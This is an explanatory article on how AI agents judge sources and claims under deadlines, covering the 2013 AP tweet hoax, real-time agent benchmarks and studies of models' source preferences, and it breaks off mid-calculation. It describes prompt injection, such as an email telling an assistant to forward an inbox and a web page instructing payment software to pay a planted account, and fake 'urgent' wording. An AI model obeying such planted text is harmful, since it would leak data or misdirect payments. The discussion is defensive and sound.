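# How AI agents decide which sources and claims to trust when time is short

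## The problem of trusting before checking

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as paying invoices, placing trades or sending messages, as well as produce text. Today it is usually a program that a developer has built around a large language model. Most of its actions depend on premises, which are claims that must be true for the action to be right, and the agent usually gets these claims from someone else. It can check them if it has enough time. When time is short, it relies on quicker evidence: who made the claim, how reliable that source has been, and how many others agree. Automated traders faced the same problem well before language models existed, and the events of one afternoon in 2013 illustrate most of it.

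### The tweet of 23 April 2013

Shortly after 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers posted "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured" from the Associated Press's Twitter account. The AP is a news agency whose reports other outlets reprint, and the account had almost two million followers. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell from about 1,578 when the tweet appeared to a low of 1,563.03 by 1:10, according to *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013). The fall briefly erased $136.5 billion of the index's value, according to Reuters data in *Hackers send fake market-moving AP tweet on White House explosions* (Selyukh, 2013). Oil also fell, and gold rose.

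At 1:12 the Associated Press (2013) announced that hackers had taken the account and that the report was false. It had to make the announcement from a different account, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* (2013). The White House press secretary confirmed that the president was fine. Twitter suspended the hijacked account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). Reports differ slightly on when the markets recovered. The Associated Press reported that stocks, bonds and oil were roughly back where they started by 1:13, while Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* reports that the Dow Jones index made up the last of its losses at 1:18.

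The index closed up 1 percent that day, but this did not help anyone who had sold at the bottom. Some of the sellers may never have seen the tweet. Traders told Wang and colleagues that stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a holding once its price falls to a set level, may have deepened the drop. A week later, in *Meltdown Moments*, Chilton (2013), a commissioner at the US derivatives regulator, said that some people had undoubtedly lost money and then could not get back into the market.

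Whether programs or people sold first is still unclear. Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex told Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, that high-speed traders first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Programs that trade on news normally respond within milliseconds, so Hunsader thought that people made the first trades and programs followed. Dawn quotes others who thought the selling was too fast for humans. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, an article in *Theory, Culture & Society*, attributes the uncertainty to the speed of the event and the secrecy of the trading firms' code. The episode is therefore good evidence that a market will act on a claim before anyone checks it, but weaker evidence of what any particular program did.

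A consultant told Dawn that many trading systems of the time just counted positive and negative words. More elaborate services coded the who, what, where and when of a story in under a thousandth of a second, and left investment funds to rank established outlets above blogs and social media. Dow Jones's machine-readable feeds took the source's reputation into account, according to The Week's *The AP Twitter hack*. The false AP tweet did well on all these measures because its words were alarming, its apparent source was among the most reputable in the business, and it came from the agency's verified account, as The Trade's *Don’t make a hash of it!* records. A fund that ranked its sources would therefore have given the hoax more weight than one that did not.

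There were also reasons to doubt the tweet, and Popular Science's *Reddit Is More Dangerous Than The Syrian Electronic Army's Hackers* listed several within about an hour. The AP writes "BREAKING" in capitals, but the hoax tweet did not. The agency's tweets usually went out through a marketing service, and this one came from Twitter's website. The bare name "Barack Obama" broke the AP's style guide. No eyewitness reports accompanied the tweet, though the White House is in the middle of a capital city. DW adds that the story never appeared on the AP's own news wire. A program can make most of these comparisons in well under a second if somebody has recorded the AP's habits in advance. One company, Dataminr, which turns social media into alerts for clients, did send a second alert questioning the news before the AP had commented, according to The Week.

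This list looks more useful in hindsight than it would have at the time, though. A reporter in a real emergency might also forget the capitals, and the first report of any event briefly has no second report to support it. Nothing in the feed could show whether the White House was on fire, so somebody had to look. Jonathan Corpina, a trader on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, telephoned a client who worked two blocks from the White House. Wang and colleagues report that the client was staring at it and could see nothing going on.

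### How outside text reaches an agent's decision

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. A developer turns it into an agent by having another program call it in a loop. That program first combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and a record of the work so far into one long input. The model then produces an output, which may be an answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a search or sending a payment. If the output is a request, the program carries it out, adds the result to the input, and calls the model again, until the task ends.

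An agent can take in outside text at every turn of its loop, from search results, the web pages behind them, news feeds, and messages from people or other agents. Memory is a less obvious source. Many agents save notes for later use, so a claim that an agent copied from a web page last month can reappear in its notes with no record of the claim's origin and handling, known as its provenance. All of this text joins the same input as the user's request. Labels can mark a passage as a search result, but the model must have learned to treat labeled text differently.

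Trading makes a convenient example because the decision is so compact. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, describe a trading agent as a function:

π(m, x) = (α, q, tp, sl)

Here m is a snapshot of market data (prices, volume, technical indicators) and x is all the text the agent receives (news, social media posts, company fundamentals, analysts' comments). The agent outputs an action α (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares q, and two prices, tp and sl, at which to take a profit or cut a loss. In the setting under study, programs scrape or summarise the text in x without filtering it for accuracy, and a single sentence in it can change α. Robinhood and other US brokers now let customers connect such agents to real accounts.

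Wang and Saxena describe the agent as having an input contract to treat news as evidence and act on it. A false report of a chief executive's arrest fulfils that contract as well as a true one, so the agent can make a bad trade without breaking any of its rules. They conclude that a defence that looks only at content cannot separate a fabricated report from a genuine one of the same form, and that doing so requires provenance or information from the agent's own view of the market. Unlike the word-counting programs of 2013, a language model can process a whole sentence in context and might flag the absence of other reports. It still cannot observe the White House directly, which matters when researchers replay hoaxes of this kind on current models.

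### Identity, truth and authority

When people say that an agent "trusts" a source, they may mean the agent accepts that the source is who it claims to be, that what the source says is true, or that the source has the authority to tell the agent what to do. Each of these requires different evidence, so establishing one does not establish the others.

Identity is the most mechanical thing to check. Passwords, digital signatures and verified badges all help, though they often establish less than they seem to. The badge on the Associated Press's account showed that the account belonged to the AP, but not that anybody at the AP had written the message. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* alleges that the group sent its targets deceptive emails and used stolen usernames and passwords to hijack accounts. The department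 later announced an indictment that names the AP among the targets. According to DW, an AP reporter said on the day of the hack that some of the staff had received a well-disguised phishing email less than an hour before it.

A genuine source can still be wrong. Four days before the hoax, according to Popular Science, a Reddit contributor tweeted the name of a missing student as a possible suspect in the Boston Marathon bombing, citing the police scanner. Nobody had stolen his account, and he seems to have believed what he wrote. But a journalist searched the scanner logs and found nothing like the name, and the FBI identified other men. Conversely, an anonymous account with no history may be the first to post a photograph of a real fire.

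A source can be accurate and still lack the authority to give an agent instructions. Suppose an agent that handles email opens a message from a colleague of its user, who proposes a meeting at ten and then says the assistant should forward him the entire inbox. The colleague may be who he says he is, and the meeting may really be at ten, but he has no right to direct someone else's assistant. Such text, planted for an agent to read and mistake for a command, is called a prompt injection.

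Developers have worked hard on this last problem. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, uses a "chain of command" to give each instruction a level of authority. When instructions conflict, the company's own rules come first, then the developer's, then the user's. Text that arrives through a tool, such as a web page or an email, has no authority by default, and the model should treat any commands inside it as information. OpenAI reports that training models on tasks with conflicting instructions made them more robust to prompt injections in tool outputs.

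A perfect chain of command would still have let the AP tweet through, because the tweet made a claim about the world and gave no orders. If an agent let no claims from news feeds affect its decisions, the feeds would be useless to it. Wang and Saxena make the same distinction in computer security terms. Prompt injection attacks the control plane, the instructions that govern the agent, while a fake headline attacks the data plane, the information those instructions tell the agent to use. Defending an agent against prompt injection does very little to protect it from fake headlines.

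Computer scientists were already writing rules for trust in the 1990s. In his 1994 doctoral thesis, Stephen Marsh aimed to formalise trust so that a program could compute it. In 1996 Matt Blaze and colleagues proposed "trust management", in which a system permits an action if the requester shows sufficient credentials, regardless of who the requester is. The field that grew around such work, computational trust, later gave online markets reputation scores, which are calculated from a party's past behaviour or from other people's ratings of it.

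### Why shortcuts are unavoidable, and why they can be exploited

Sometimes an agent must act before it can finish checking a claim. More often, it has time to check any one of several premises but not all of them, so it must act with some unchecked. The AP's correction came about four minutes after the tweet, roughly two minutes after the market had hit bottom.

Waiting was the right policy that day, but only because the report was false. John Carey, a fund manager, told Wang and colleagues that if it had been true, the drop would have been just the beginning. A trader who always waited for confirmation would have come through the hoax unharmed but would have been among the last to sell in a real emergency. Never acting on unconfirmed reports is also a shortcut, and it can fail when a report is true.

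More time does not entirely remove the difficulty either. Corpina's telephone call was an excellent check, but Corpina still took a client's word for what was outside the window. Checks generally end with a source that somebody accepts without checking further. Extra time lets the checker reach a better source before stopping.

So some shortcut there must be, and a sensible developer will pick one with a good record. The trouble is that the record comes from a period when few people had a reason to defeat it. Consider a credibility cue, a surface feature such as a named source or a "breaking" label that makes a claim look reliable whether or not it is. How much the cue should move an agent depends on a ratio:

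P(cue | claim true) / P(cue | claim false)

To get its new odds that a claim is true, the agent multiplies its prior odds by the share of true reports that carry a cue divided by the share of false reports that do. In an invented example, 90 percent of true reports carry the cue and 3 percent of false ones do, so the ratio is 30, and a claim that started at even odds becomes about 97 percent likely to be true. If the people who write false reports learn about the cue and add it to 90 percent of their work, the ratio falls to 1 and the claim stays at 50 percent. An agent that still uses the old ratio will remain 97 percent confident and be wrong half the time.

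How fast this happens depends on how hard the cue is to fake. Anybody can type "Breaking", but control of the AP's account was much harder to get, so the account was much better evidence. Its reliability also made it worth stealing, because the more money moved on the AP's word, the more damage someone could do with its password in a few minutes. According to Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading*, the trading algorithms worked as designed. No one had to tamper with them, because a false tweet from the account was enough to trigger trades.

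The hackers may not have been targeting the traders. Some experts told Dawn that the wording seemed designed for computers to pick up, but Popular Science took the group for pranksters, and the U.S. Department of Justice lists charges that include a terrorism hoax but not market manipulation. A shortcut that fails this badly when nobody is trying to exploit it would presumably do worse against someone who had studied it.

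### A payment before the cutoff

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its bills. The agent must pay a supplier before a cutoff time today, and it needs the supplier's bank account details to do so. A registry of suppliers' payment details lists account A, but three online directories list account B. Exactly one of the two accounts is right.

The identity question is whether the agent has reached the real registry and directories or copies that somebody has put in their place. The truth question is whether the money should go to account A or account B, and reaching the genuine websites does not settle this. The registry may hold an old account that the supplier has since closed. The directories may have copied one another, in which case their agreement is not corroboration, because that requires a second source that did not copy the first. Or a fraudster may have planted account B in the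 hope that a payment agent would count listings. The authority question is who can instruct the agent. A directory page might include a line telling payment software to use account B immediately, but the page has no authority to give the agent that instruction, as the company's staff do.

Let p be the probability that A is right, so that B is right with probability 1 − p. The agent has until the cutoff to estimate p and decide what to do. It can pay A or pay B. It can use some of the remaining time to check, for example by messaging the supplier, who may not reply in time. Or it can pay neither, and the company bears the cost of a late payment.

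## What a deadline does to an agent

The payment agent must first find out how long it has, which depends on the kind of limit it faces. The simplest is a fixed cutoff. If the bank accepts today's payments until 4 p.m., a payment at 3:59 is as good as one at noon, so the agent loses nothing by thinking until the last safe moment. A trading agent can lose money by waiting, because the price moves while it thinks. Other agents have a budget, where the developer caps the money an agent may spend on a task or the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model produces) it may use. An agent can use up its budget hours before the deadline.

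Someone may also simply write that a matter is urgent. This is a claim about a time limit, which may be true or false, and making it does not change the bank's cutoff.

### When to stop thinking

An agent that may have to act at any moment always needs an answer ready. An anytime algorithm provides one by finding a rough answer quickly and then improving it, so that it can return the best answer so far whenever it is interrupted. For example, a route planner might first find any passable route and then spend the remaining time shortening it. If a planner instead reports a route only after comparing all of them, a driver who has to leave before it finishes will have no route.

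Metareasoning is deciding whether further thought is worth its cost. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, trace the idea to Herbert Simon, who argued in 1955 that people with limited time and memory set a threshold and stop at the first option that meets it. Boddy and Dean studied the design of agents that plan under time limits in 1994. In 2020 Lieder and Griffiths described good reasoning as whatever maximises expected utility minus the cost of computation. For an agent that has already thought for t seconds, this suggests thinking for another Δ seconds only if

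E[V(t + Δ)] − V(t) > C(Δ)

Here V(t) is the value of acting on the best answer available at time t, E is an expected value, and C(Δ) is the value lost to the extra thinking, including the loss from delay.

In a hypothetical example, a trading agent's decision is worth $100 after one second of thought, $130 after two and $140 after three, but each second of delay costs $15 because the price is moving. Thinking for two seconds instead of one adds $30, which is more than the delay costs. A third second would add only $10, so the agent should trade after two. If the price were fixed until a cutoff at three seconds, delay would cost nothing and the agent should use all three. A message urging the agent to hurry doesn't change this calculation unless it contains accurate information about the market or the cutoff.

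This rule is hard to apply because the agent has to estimate what another second of thinking will add before it has done that thinking. A developer can measure the gain on earlier tasks of the same kind, but the new task may differ. The rule also covers only the next step, so the agent stops too soon when a line of thought becomes useful only at the end.

Language models may do some of this weighing without specific training. Hu and colleagues gave models a puzzle in which two of up to 16 variables determined an outcome. As the number of variables grew, the models tended to switch from testing pairs one by one to eliminating many pairs at a time, although nobody had explicitly rewarded them for saving effort. But the puzzle had no time limit, and the models wrote more as it got larger, so the result doesn't show that they can stop on time.

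### Games that keep running

Most tests of agents freeze the world while the model thinks. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, write the reward for an agent in a moving world as

r = Σ R(a(t+Δt) | E(t+Δt))

The agent observes the world at time t and takes Δt to choose an action. The reward depends on the environment at t + Δt, when the action arrives, so a decision that was good for time t can be bad by then.

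*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three games. The player crosses lanes of traffic in Freeway, eats apples that soon disappear in Snake, and shares a kitchen with a scripted partner in Overcooked. The clock counts tokens so that results do not depend on the computer's speed. The game advances one step every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens. If the model has not chosen a move by then, the program makes a default one, such as continuing in the same direction.

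An agent that reasoned at length before acting scored 0.92 out of 1 at the slowest setting and 0.05 at the fastest. It often carried out a plan for a position that no longer existed. The score of a reactive agent, which had to choose a move within every step, stayed steady as the clock sped up. However, it fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder, because the agent went for the nearest reward and ran into traps.

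When Wen and colleagues forced DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to stop at a token limit, it usually produced no usable move. It scored 0.01, against 0.39 for a reactive agent built on a model that does not reason at length. A reasoning model is therefore not automatically an anytime algorithm, which can return a usable answer whenever it is stopped, and a developer who only imposes a time limit on one may get nothing back.

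Newer models still face a conflict between speed and quality. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options in about half a second. When the games paused during each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of six game types. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Speed alone did not determine the scores, since the best model in the comparison was slower than Jev, and even that model averaged only 16.62.

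The loss can be even larger when agents have to coordinate. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had four agents collect coins together in a shooting game. Agents running on Gemini-3.1 Pro scored 0.78 out of 1 when the game paused for their decisions and 0.04 when it advanced every 40 milliseconds. The model typically took 3.2 seconds to respond, so the game moved about 80 steps between its decisions. A simple rule-based bot scored about 0.33 in both conditions.

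How much quality to give up for speed depends on the task. Kang and colleagues made models faster by rounding the numbers in their internal calculations more coarsely, which also makes the models less accurate. In the fighting game Street Fighter and in simulated trading, results improved as the models sped up, then worsened once they made too many mistakes. The best settings raised the win rate by up to 80 percent and the daily trading yield by up to 26.52 percent. Poor decisions did more harm in trading, where small models often misread price patterns badly enough to lose the advantage of their speed. The size of the trading gain depends partly on the formula Kang and colleagues chose for giving faster agents better prices in the simulated exchange.

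### Pairing a fast model with a slow one

A developer can also run two models at once. In Wen and colleagues' AgileThinker design, a slow model reasons continuously about a frozen copy of the game. Near the end of each step, a fast model receives the latest position and whatever the slow model has written so far, then chooses a move. The fast model can use unfinished reasoning, so the pair works much like an anytime algorithm.

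AgileThinker scored 0.58 at the fastest clock setting, where the slow model alone scored 0.05. On the hardest games it scored 0.50, compared with 0.15 for the reactive agent. It also won in all three games when Wen and colleagues used real time, although each step then lasted six minutes, which is much slower than a market. The developer must still decide how much of each step to reserve for the fast model. Out of 8,000 tokens, the best share for the fast model was about 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games.

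An agent can instead act first and check afterwards. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rescues objects from simulated fires, floods and winds. A fixed rule or a stored plan chooses each action almost immediately, while a language model checks in the background whether the action still makes sense and replaces it if not. The agent also measures how much the scene has changed since it made its plan, and replans when the change passes a threshold.

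When thinking time counted, the full system saved 44 percent of the objects' value, compared with 25 percent for the best agent that waited for a language model before each action. Adding the background check raised the rule-based agent's result from 19 to 37 percent. But a language model that planned several rescues ahead reached 40 percent without the check, so planning early contributed most of the full system's advantage. Acting first also suits this task because many mistakes can be reversed, such as walking toward the wrong object. It would be riskier for a company making payments, which it may not be able to recall.

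The slow model can even finish its work before play starts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections in paused games, and write short instructions for Jev. They kept new instructions only if they raised Jev's score on separate tasks. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with no calls to the slow model during play. An agent that judges sources could presumably prepare the same way, by working out rules for ranking them before it faces a deadline.

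Extra components that run during the task can make an agent perform worse when time is short. In the shooting game, Wang and colleagues gave Gemini-3.1 Pro a memory and a multi-step reasoning routine, which raised its typical response time from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. The additions helped when the game waited for the model to respond, but only slightly when the game advanced every 250 milliseconds. At 40 milliseconds, the model did better without them.

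### Training against the clock

These designs mostly work around models trained in environments that pause until the model acts. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on versions of Frogger and Snake that kept moving while it reasoned. At first the game advanced every 1,600 tokens. After every 40 training steps, the interval shrank by a fixed proportion (about a fifth for a target of 50 tokens), reaching its target by step 640. The program also inserted each new position into the model's reasoning as it appeared, so the model could revise its decision partway through.

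When the interval fell from 400 to 50 tokens in testing, this model lost 18 percent of its reward on the kinds of task it had trained on. A model that had trained in a frozen world lost at least 97 percent. To find out which ingredient mattered, Schneider and colleagues added them one at a time in Snake:

| Training method | Familiar tasks, 50 tokens per step | Unfamiliar task, 50 tokens per step |
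|---|---|---|
| Frozen world | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Add a running clock | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Add new positions during reasoning | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Add gradually rising time pressure | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The running clock accounted for most of the difference. Gradually increasing the time pressure helped a lot on familiar tasks but barely helped on the unfamiliar one at this speed. A model that has learned to pace itself in Snake may therefore need separate training to pace itself when paying bills.

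### A countdown and a phrase

An agent may also know its deadline and fail to act on it. In Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest played a hiring manager and a job candidate. They had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on seven issues, such as salary and vacation. Each message used up the time it would take to speak at 150 words a minute. Some pairs were told only the total time at the start, while others were also told at every turn how many seconds remained.

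The pairs without a countdown closed 12 of 300 deals, and those with one closed 97 of 300. The offers were about equally good in both groups, but the agents with a countdown accepted far more of them. The last offer was worth an average of about 19,500 points to the two sides combined, compared with 9,000 if both took their outside options, so many of the lost deals were probably worth taking. The same model reached agreement at least 98 percent of the time when the limit was a number of turns, so it could negotiate but did not reliably adjust to passing seconds.

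Sehgal and colleagues then replaced the countdown with a fixed phrase, "Deadline approaching-act with urgency", at every turn. The phrase gave no information about how much time was left, yet it produced more deals than the countdown. The difference was statistically clear at 360 seconds and across the three time limits combined. They suggest that the harder step for the model was turning time pressure into a change of strategy.

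Other reminders had mixed effects. Repeating the total time at each turn raised the same model's closure rate only from 2.3 to 6.7 percent, while a countdown in the same batch of tests raised it to 23 percent. Telling the model to work out the remaining time itself led to a rate of 35.7 percent, compared with 23.7 percent for a countdown. For GPT-5-mini, however, that instruction did slightly worse than no help. The countdown produced a statistically clear gain in only five of ten model configurations. All these models date from 2025, and current ones may respond differently.

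Urgent wording can change a model's behaviour even when there is no deadline. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, added sentences such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to questions for six openly available models. Answers became 5 to 11 percent shorter on average, depending on the question set. Accuracy hardly changed on the two easier sets and rose for most models on the hardest. However, these were test questions, and the models had no outside claims to verify.

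In the negotiation, too, the urgency was genuine and agreeing was usually sensible. But the phrase worked without telling the agent how much time was left, and anyone who can get text in front of an agent can write a similar phrase. A supplier might do so honestly to get paid sooner, or a fraudster to discourage checking. A developer can at least use a trusted clock to tell the agent how many seconds remain at each turn, and have it check any "urgent" in an email against that number. Sehgal and colleagues tested the phrase and the countdown separately, so their results do not show whether an accurate countdown would protect an agent from a false "urgent".

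These experiments all measure whether agents act in time, not how well they judge sources. The games gave players accurate positions, though these were sometimes out of date by the time a move arrived, and the traders all received the same market data. None of the experiments gave agents the same conflicting sources with a shorter deadline. Such a test could show whether agents rely more on a famous name or a majority when hurried. Whether thinking longer improves an agent's judgement of sources is also a separate question from whether it delays a move in Snake.

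### The payment agent's clock

Suppose it is 3:40 p.m. and the bank's cutoff is 4:00. Sending the payment takes two minutes, and the company wants three more in reserve, so the agent must decide by 3:55. That leaves 900 seconds. Wen and colleagues measured about 0.047 seconds per token for DeepSeek's models. At that speed, the agent could produce roughly 19,000 tokens if it did nothing else.

If the agent may want to ask the supplier which account is right, it should send the message near the start, so that it can compare the registry with the directories while it waits. The program around the model should track the time and show it to the model at every turn. The developer also has to choose a default action for the program to take at 3:55 if the model is still reasoning.

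## Which sources language models trust by default

If the payment agent's developer has written no rule for choosing between the registry and the directories, the agent will still choose, because its language model has learned from training which kinds of source to favour. Researchers say a model has a source preference when it picks one source's version more often than another's, even when the two differ in no other way. This pattern in the model's choices may differ from what it writes when someone asks about sources.

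### The same story under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of an outlet's name by giving twelve models pairs of news stories with the same meaning. The two stories in each pair were labelled with different outlets, and the models were asked which story met higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would pick each outlet about half the time. Many models consistently favoured the same outlets, and larger models tended to have stronger preferences. Models with strong preferences also ranked the outlets similarly, possibly because they had trained on many of the same web pages. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small.

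The models' preferences depended on the subject. In a version with research papers, they chose a paper labelled NEJM, a leading medical journal, 96 percent of the time for health topics and 19 percent for computer vision. They chose Best Buy, an electronics retailer, in 97 percent of comparisons for electronics and 51 percent for groceries. So fame alone didn't determine their choices, although a few prestigious general journals ranked highly in every field.

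The models were less reliable at linking an outlet to its social media accounts. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons when the label gave its name, but in only 53 percent when the label gave its handle, @apfactcheck. An agent that reads a social media feed might therefore trust a genuine outlet too little. Khan and colleagues also warn that an agent might trust a fraudster who makes up a handle resembling a trusted name.

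They then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that groups left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles they picked. An instruction not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. Instructions may work better when they tell a model what to look for rather than what to ignore. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price raised how often it chose the cheapest offer from 48.4 to 70 percent.

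### When two sources disagree on a fact

In those comparisons the model never had to decide which source was right. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models two tables that disagreed on one fact about a fictional person, building or company, such as someone's nationality. Both values were equally plausible, and the models could not have learned the answer in training because the subject did not exist. The sources were also invented, so no real outlet's history could affect the result. Each model received all 7,440 conflicts in both orders.

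For each conflict, Schuster and colleagues measured how much the answer changed when they named the sources:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

In a made-up case, a model gives answer A a probability of 50 percent when neither table has a source. When a government agency backs A and a newspaper backs B, the probability rises to 70 percent. Subtracting the first probability from the second gives a source preference of 20 points in favour of the agency. The subtraction removes any preference the model already had for A, for instance because of A's position on the page.

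Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Every model also favoured a table with any named source over one marked as having no source. Newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers ranked higher, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

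Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered", because a careful reader with nothing else to go on might refuse to answer. When neither table had a source, the probability that models gave this option ranged from 0.2 percent for two of the OLMo-2 models to 59.4 percent for Qwen2.5-32B, and most were well under half. Naming the sources usually changed this only slightly. A developer who wants the payment agent to hold a doubtful payment should probably not count on the model to do so unprompted.

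### Stated and observed preferences

Developers can't always find out which sources a model trusts by asking it. Schuster and colleagues asked models questions such as whether a given newspaper or a given person was more credible, then compared the answers with the models' choices when sources conflicted. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models preferred the same source in both cases, but significantly more strongly when asked directly. In 38, however, the model clearly favoured one source when asked and the other when it had to settle a disagreement.

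Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news accounts with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to high follower counts when choosing between stories. They also found that models treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the label gave the number of years or the founding date, though the two are equivalent.

A language model may also identify the more reliable source correctly, yet barely use that information in its decision. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two sources had the better record, and whether swapping the records changed their final choice. Three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the better source 99 to 100 percent of the time, but swapping the records changed their choices by at most 4 percentage points. Other models that were about as good at identifying the better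 source changed their choices much more. A developer therefore has to watch what a model does with conflicting claims, because only asking it which source is better could miss the problem.

### Saying it twice

The preference for institutions turned out to be easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set a government table against a social media table, then strengthened the social media side in three ways:

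| Social media side | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two users | 33.9 points |
| Two copies of the table, both from one user | 30.0 points |
| One copy of the table, naming two users | 6.2 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media version when it appeared twice, but stayed with the government when a single copy named two users. Most of the effect therefore came from repeating the text, and very little from adding a second person. A second person should count for more than repetition, because a second user might provide new support, while a user who posts the same table twice does not. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking of the sources.

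Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues took a small model, Gemma-3-4B, and kept one copy unchanged as a "teacher" while adjusting a second copy, the "student". The student practised on conflicts without repetition (U) and on the same conflicts with one table repeated (R). Training minimised

L = 0.2 × D(teacher on U, student on U) + 0.8 × D(teacher on U, student on R)

where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term keeps the student's ordinary choices close to the original model's. The second penalises it for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

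The student trained only on newspapers and private individuals, but what it learned also applied to other sources. When the model had to choose between a government table and a repeated table with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government. These results also depended on a prompt telling the model to consider credibility.

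This result is promising, but it comes from one small model that picked an answer from tables without writing out any reasoning. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that simply deleting duplicates would also have worked in their setting. On the web, though, copies often differ in wording, and two matching reports are sometimes independent. The student model also inherits the teacher model's ranking of sources, so the training cannot fix a bad ranking.

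Newer models may handle repetition better. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choice by only 2 percentage points, and having a second speaker relay it changed the choice by 5.7. Replacing the relayed report with one from a separate origin changed it by 58.7 points, which is roughly how a careful reader would respond. But when the evidence was arranged differently, whether reports shared an origin changed the model's choice by just 0.7 points.

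For the payment agent, these tendencies conflict. A registry looks more official than a directory, which favours account A, but account B appears three times. As an easy precaution, the surrounding program could merge the three identical listings into one entry that names all three directories. The older models still preferred the government when a single table had two names on it. Merging would stop repetition alone from adding weight to account B, though it would not show whether the directories copied one another.

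### Choosing from real search results

An agent on the open web rarely sees two identical items with different labels. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had twelve models search the web for products, hotels and research papers in response to 4,822 requests. The models included several from 2026, such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, though many were the faster, cheaper versions a developer might pick for an agent with a deadline.

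To compare sources fairly, Song and colleagues paired items that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and rotated the search results so that every item appeared in every position. They then scored each site using a statistical model like those that rank players from match results. A score of +10 means that a language model chose the site's items about 10 percentage points more often than an average site's. All twelve models favoured Walmart and ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

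A preference that only settles ties does little harm to the user, so Song and colleagues paired items where one met every requirement the other did, plus one more. They counted the cases in which the agent picked exactly one of the two. When the weaker item came from a favoured site and the stronger one from an avoided site, the agent chose the weaker item 68 percent of the time in the median case. It chose the weaker item 2 percent of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19 percent of the time when it had no clear preference about either site.

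Some of that gap might reflect real differences that the list of requirements missed, such as a reliable returns policy. Another language model judged which requirements each item met, using only titles and short extracts. But when Song and colleagues swapped the sites' names and addresses between otherwise unchanged products, GPT-5.6-Luna chose a product 27 percentage points more often when it appeared under a favoured site, and Llama-4-Maverick 64.7 points more often. The effect was smaller for hotels.

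They also showed how such a preference can arise by training three small models to choose which of two invented retailers' products better met a request. When the same retailer had the better product in 80 percent of the training examples, the models later chose that retailer 70 to 75 percent of the time when both products were equally good. When each retailer had the better product equally often in training, the models chose each about 50 percent of the time. The same balanced training reduced an existing preference for Amazon from 54–63 percent to 50–52 percent.

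Someone who can't retrain a model can still weaken its preference for certain retailers by changing what it reads. Song and colleagues noticed that when a listing gave no price, agents sometimes justified choosing a favoured retailer by saying that it was usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings reduced how often five models chose the favoured retailer by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that a website's address had nothing to do with price made almost no difference, but telling them that the other retailer was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points.

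Supplying the price is the better remedy because it replaces a guess with a fact, but somebody has to find the price in time. The claim about the other retailer may be false, and making it requires the developer to know which retailer the model avoids. The claim could also create a new bias as easily as it removes the old one.

### Plausible methods, impossible numbers

An anonymous source can gain weight by describing its methods well. In Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. In one scenario, an analyst estimates from 2,400 accounts that a company keeps 75 percent of its customers. The standard error for a sample that size is

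√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.009

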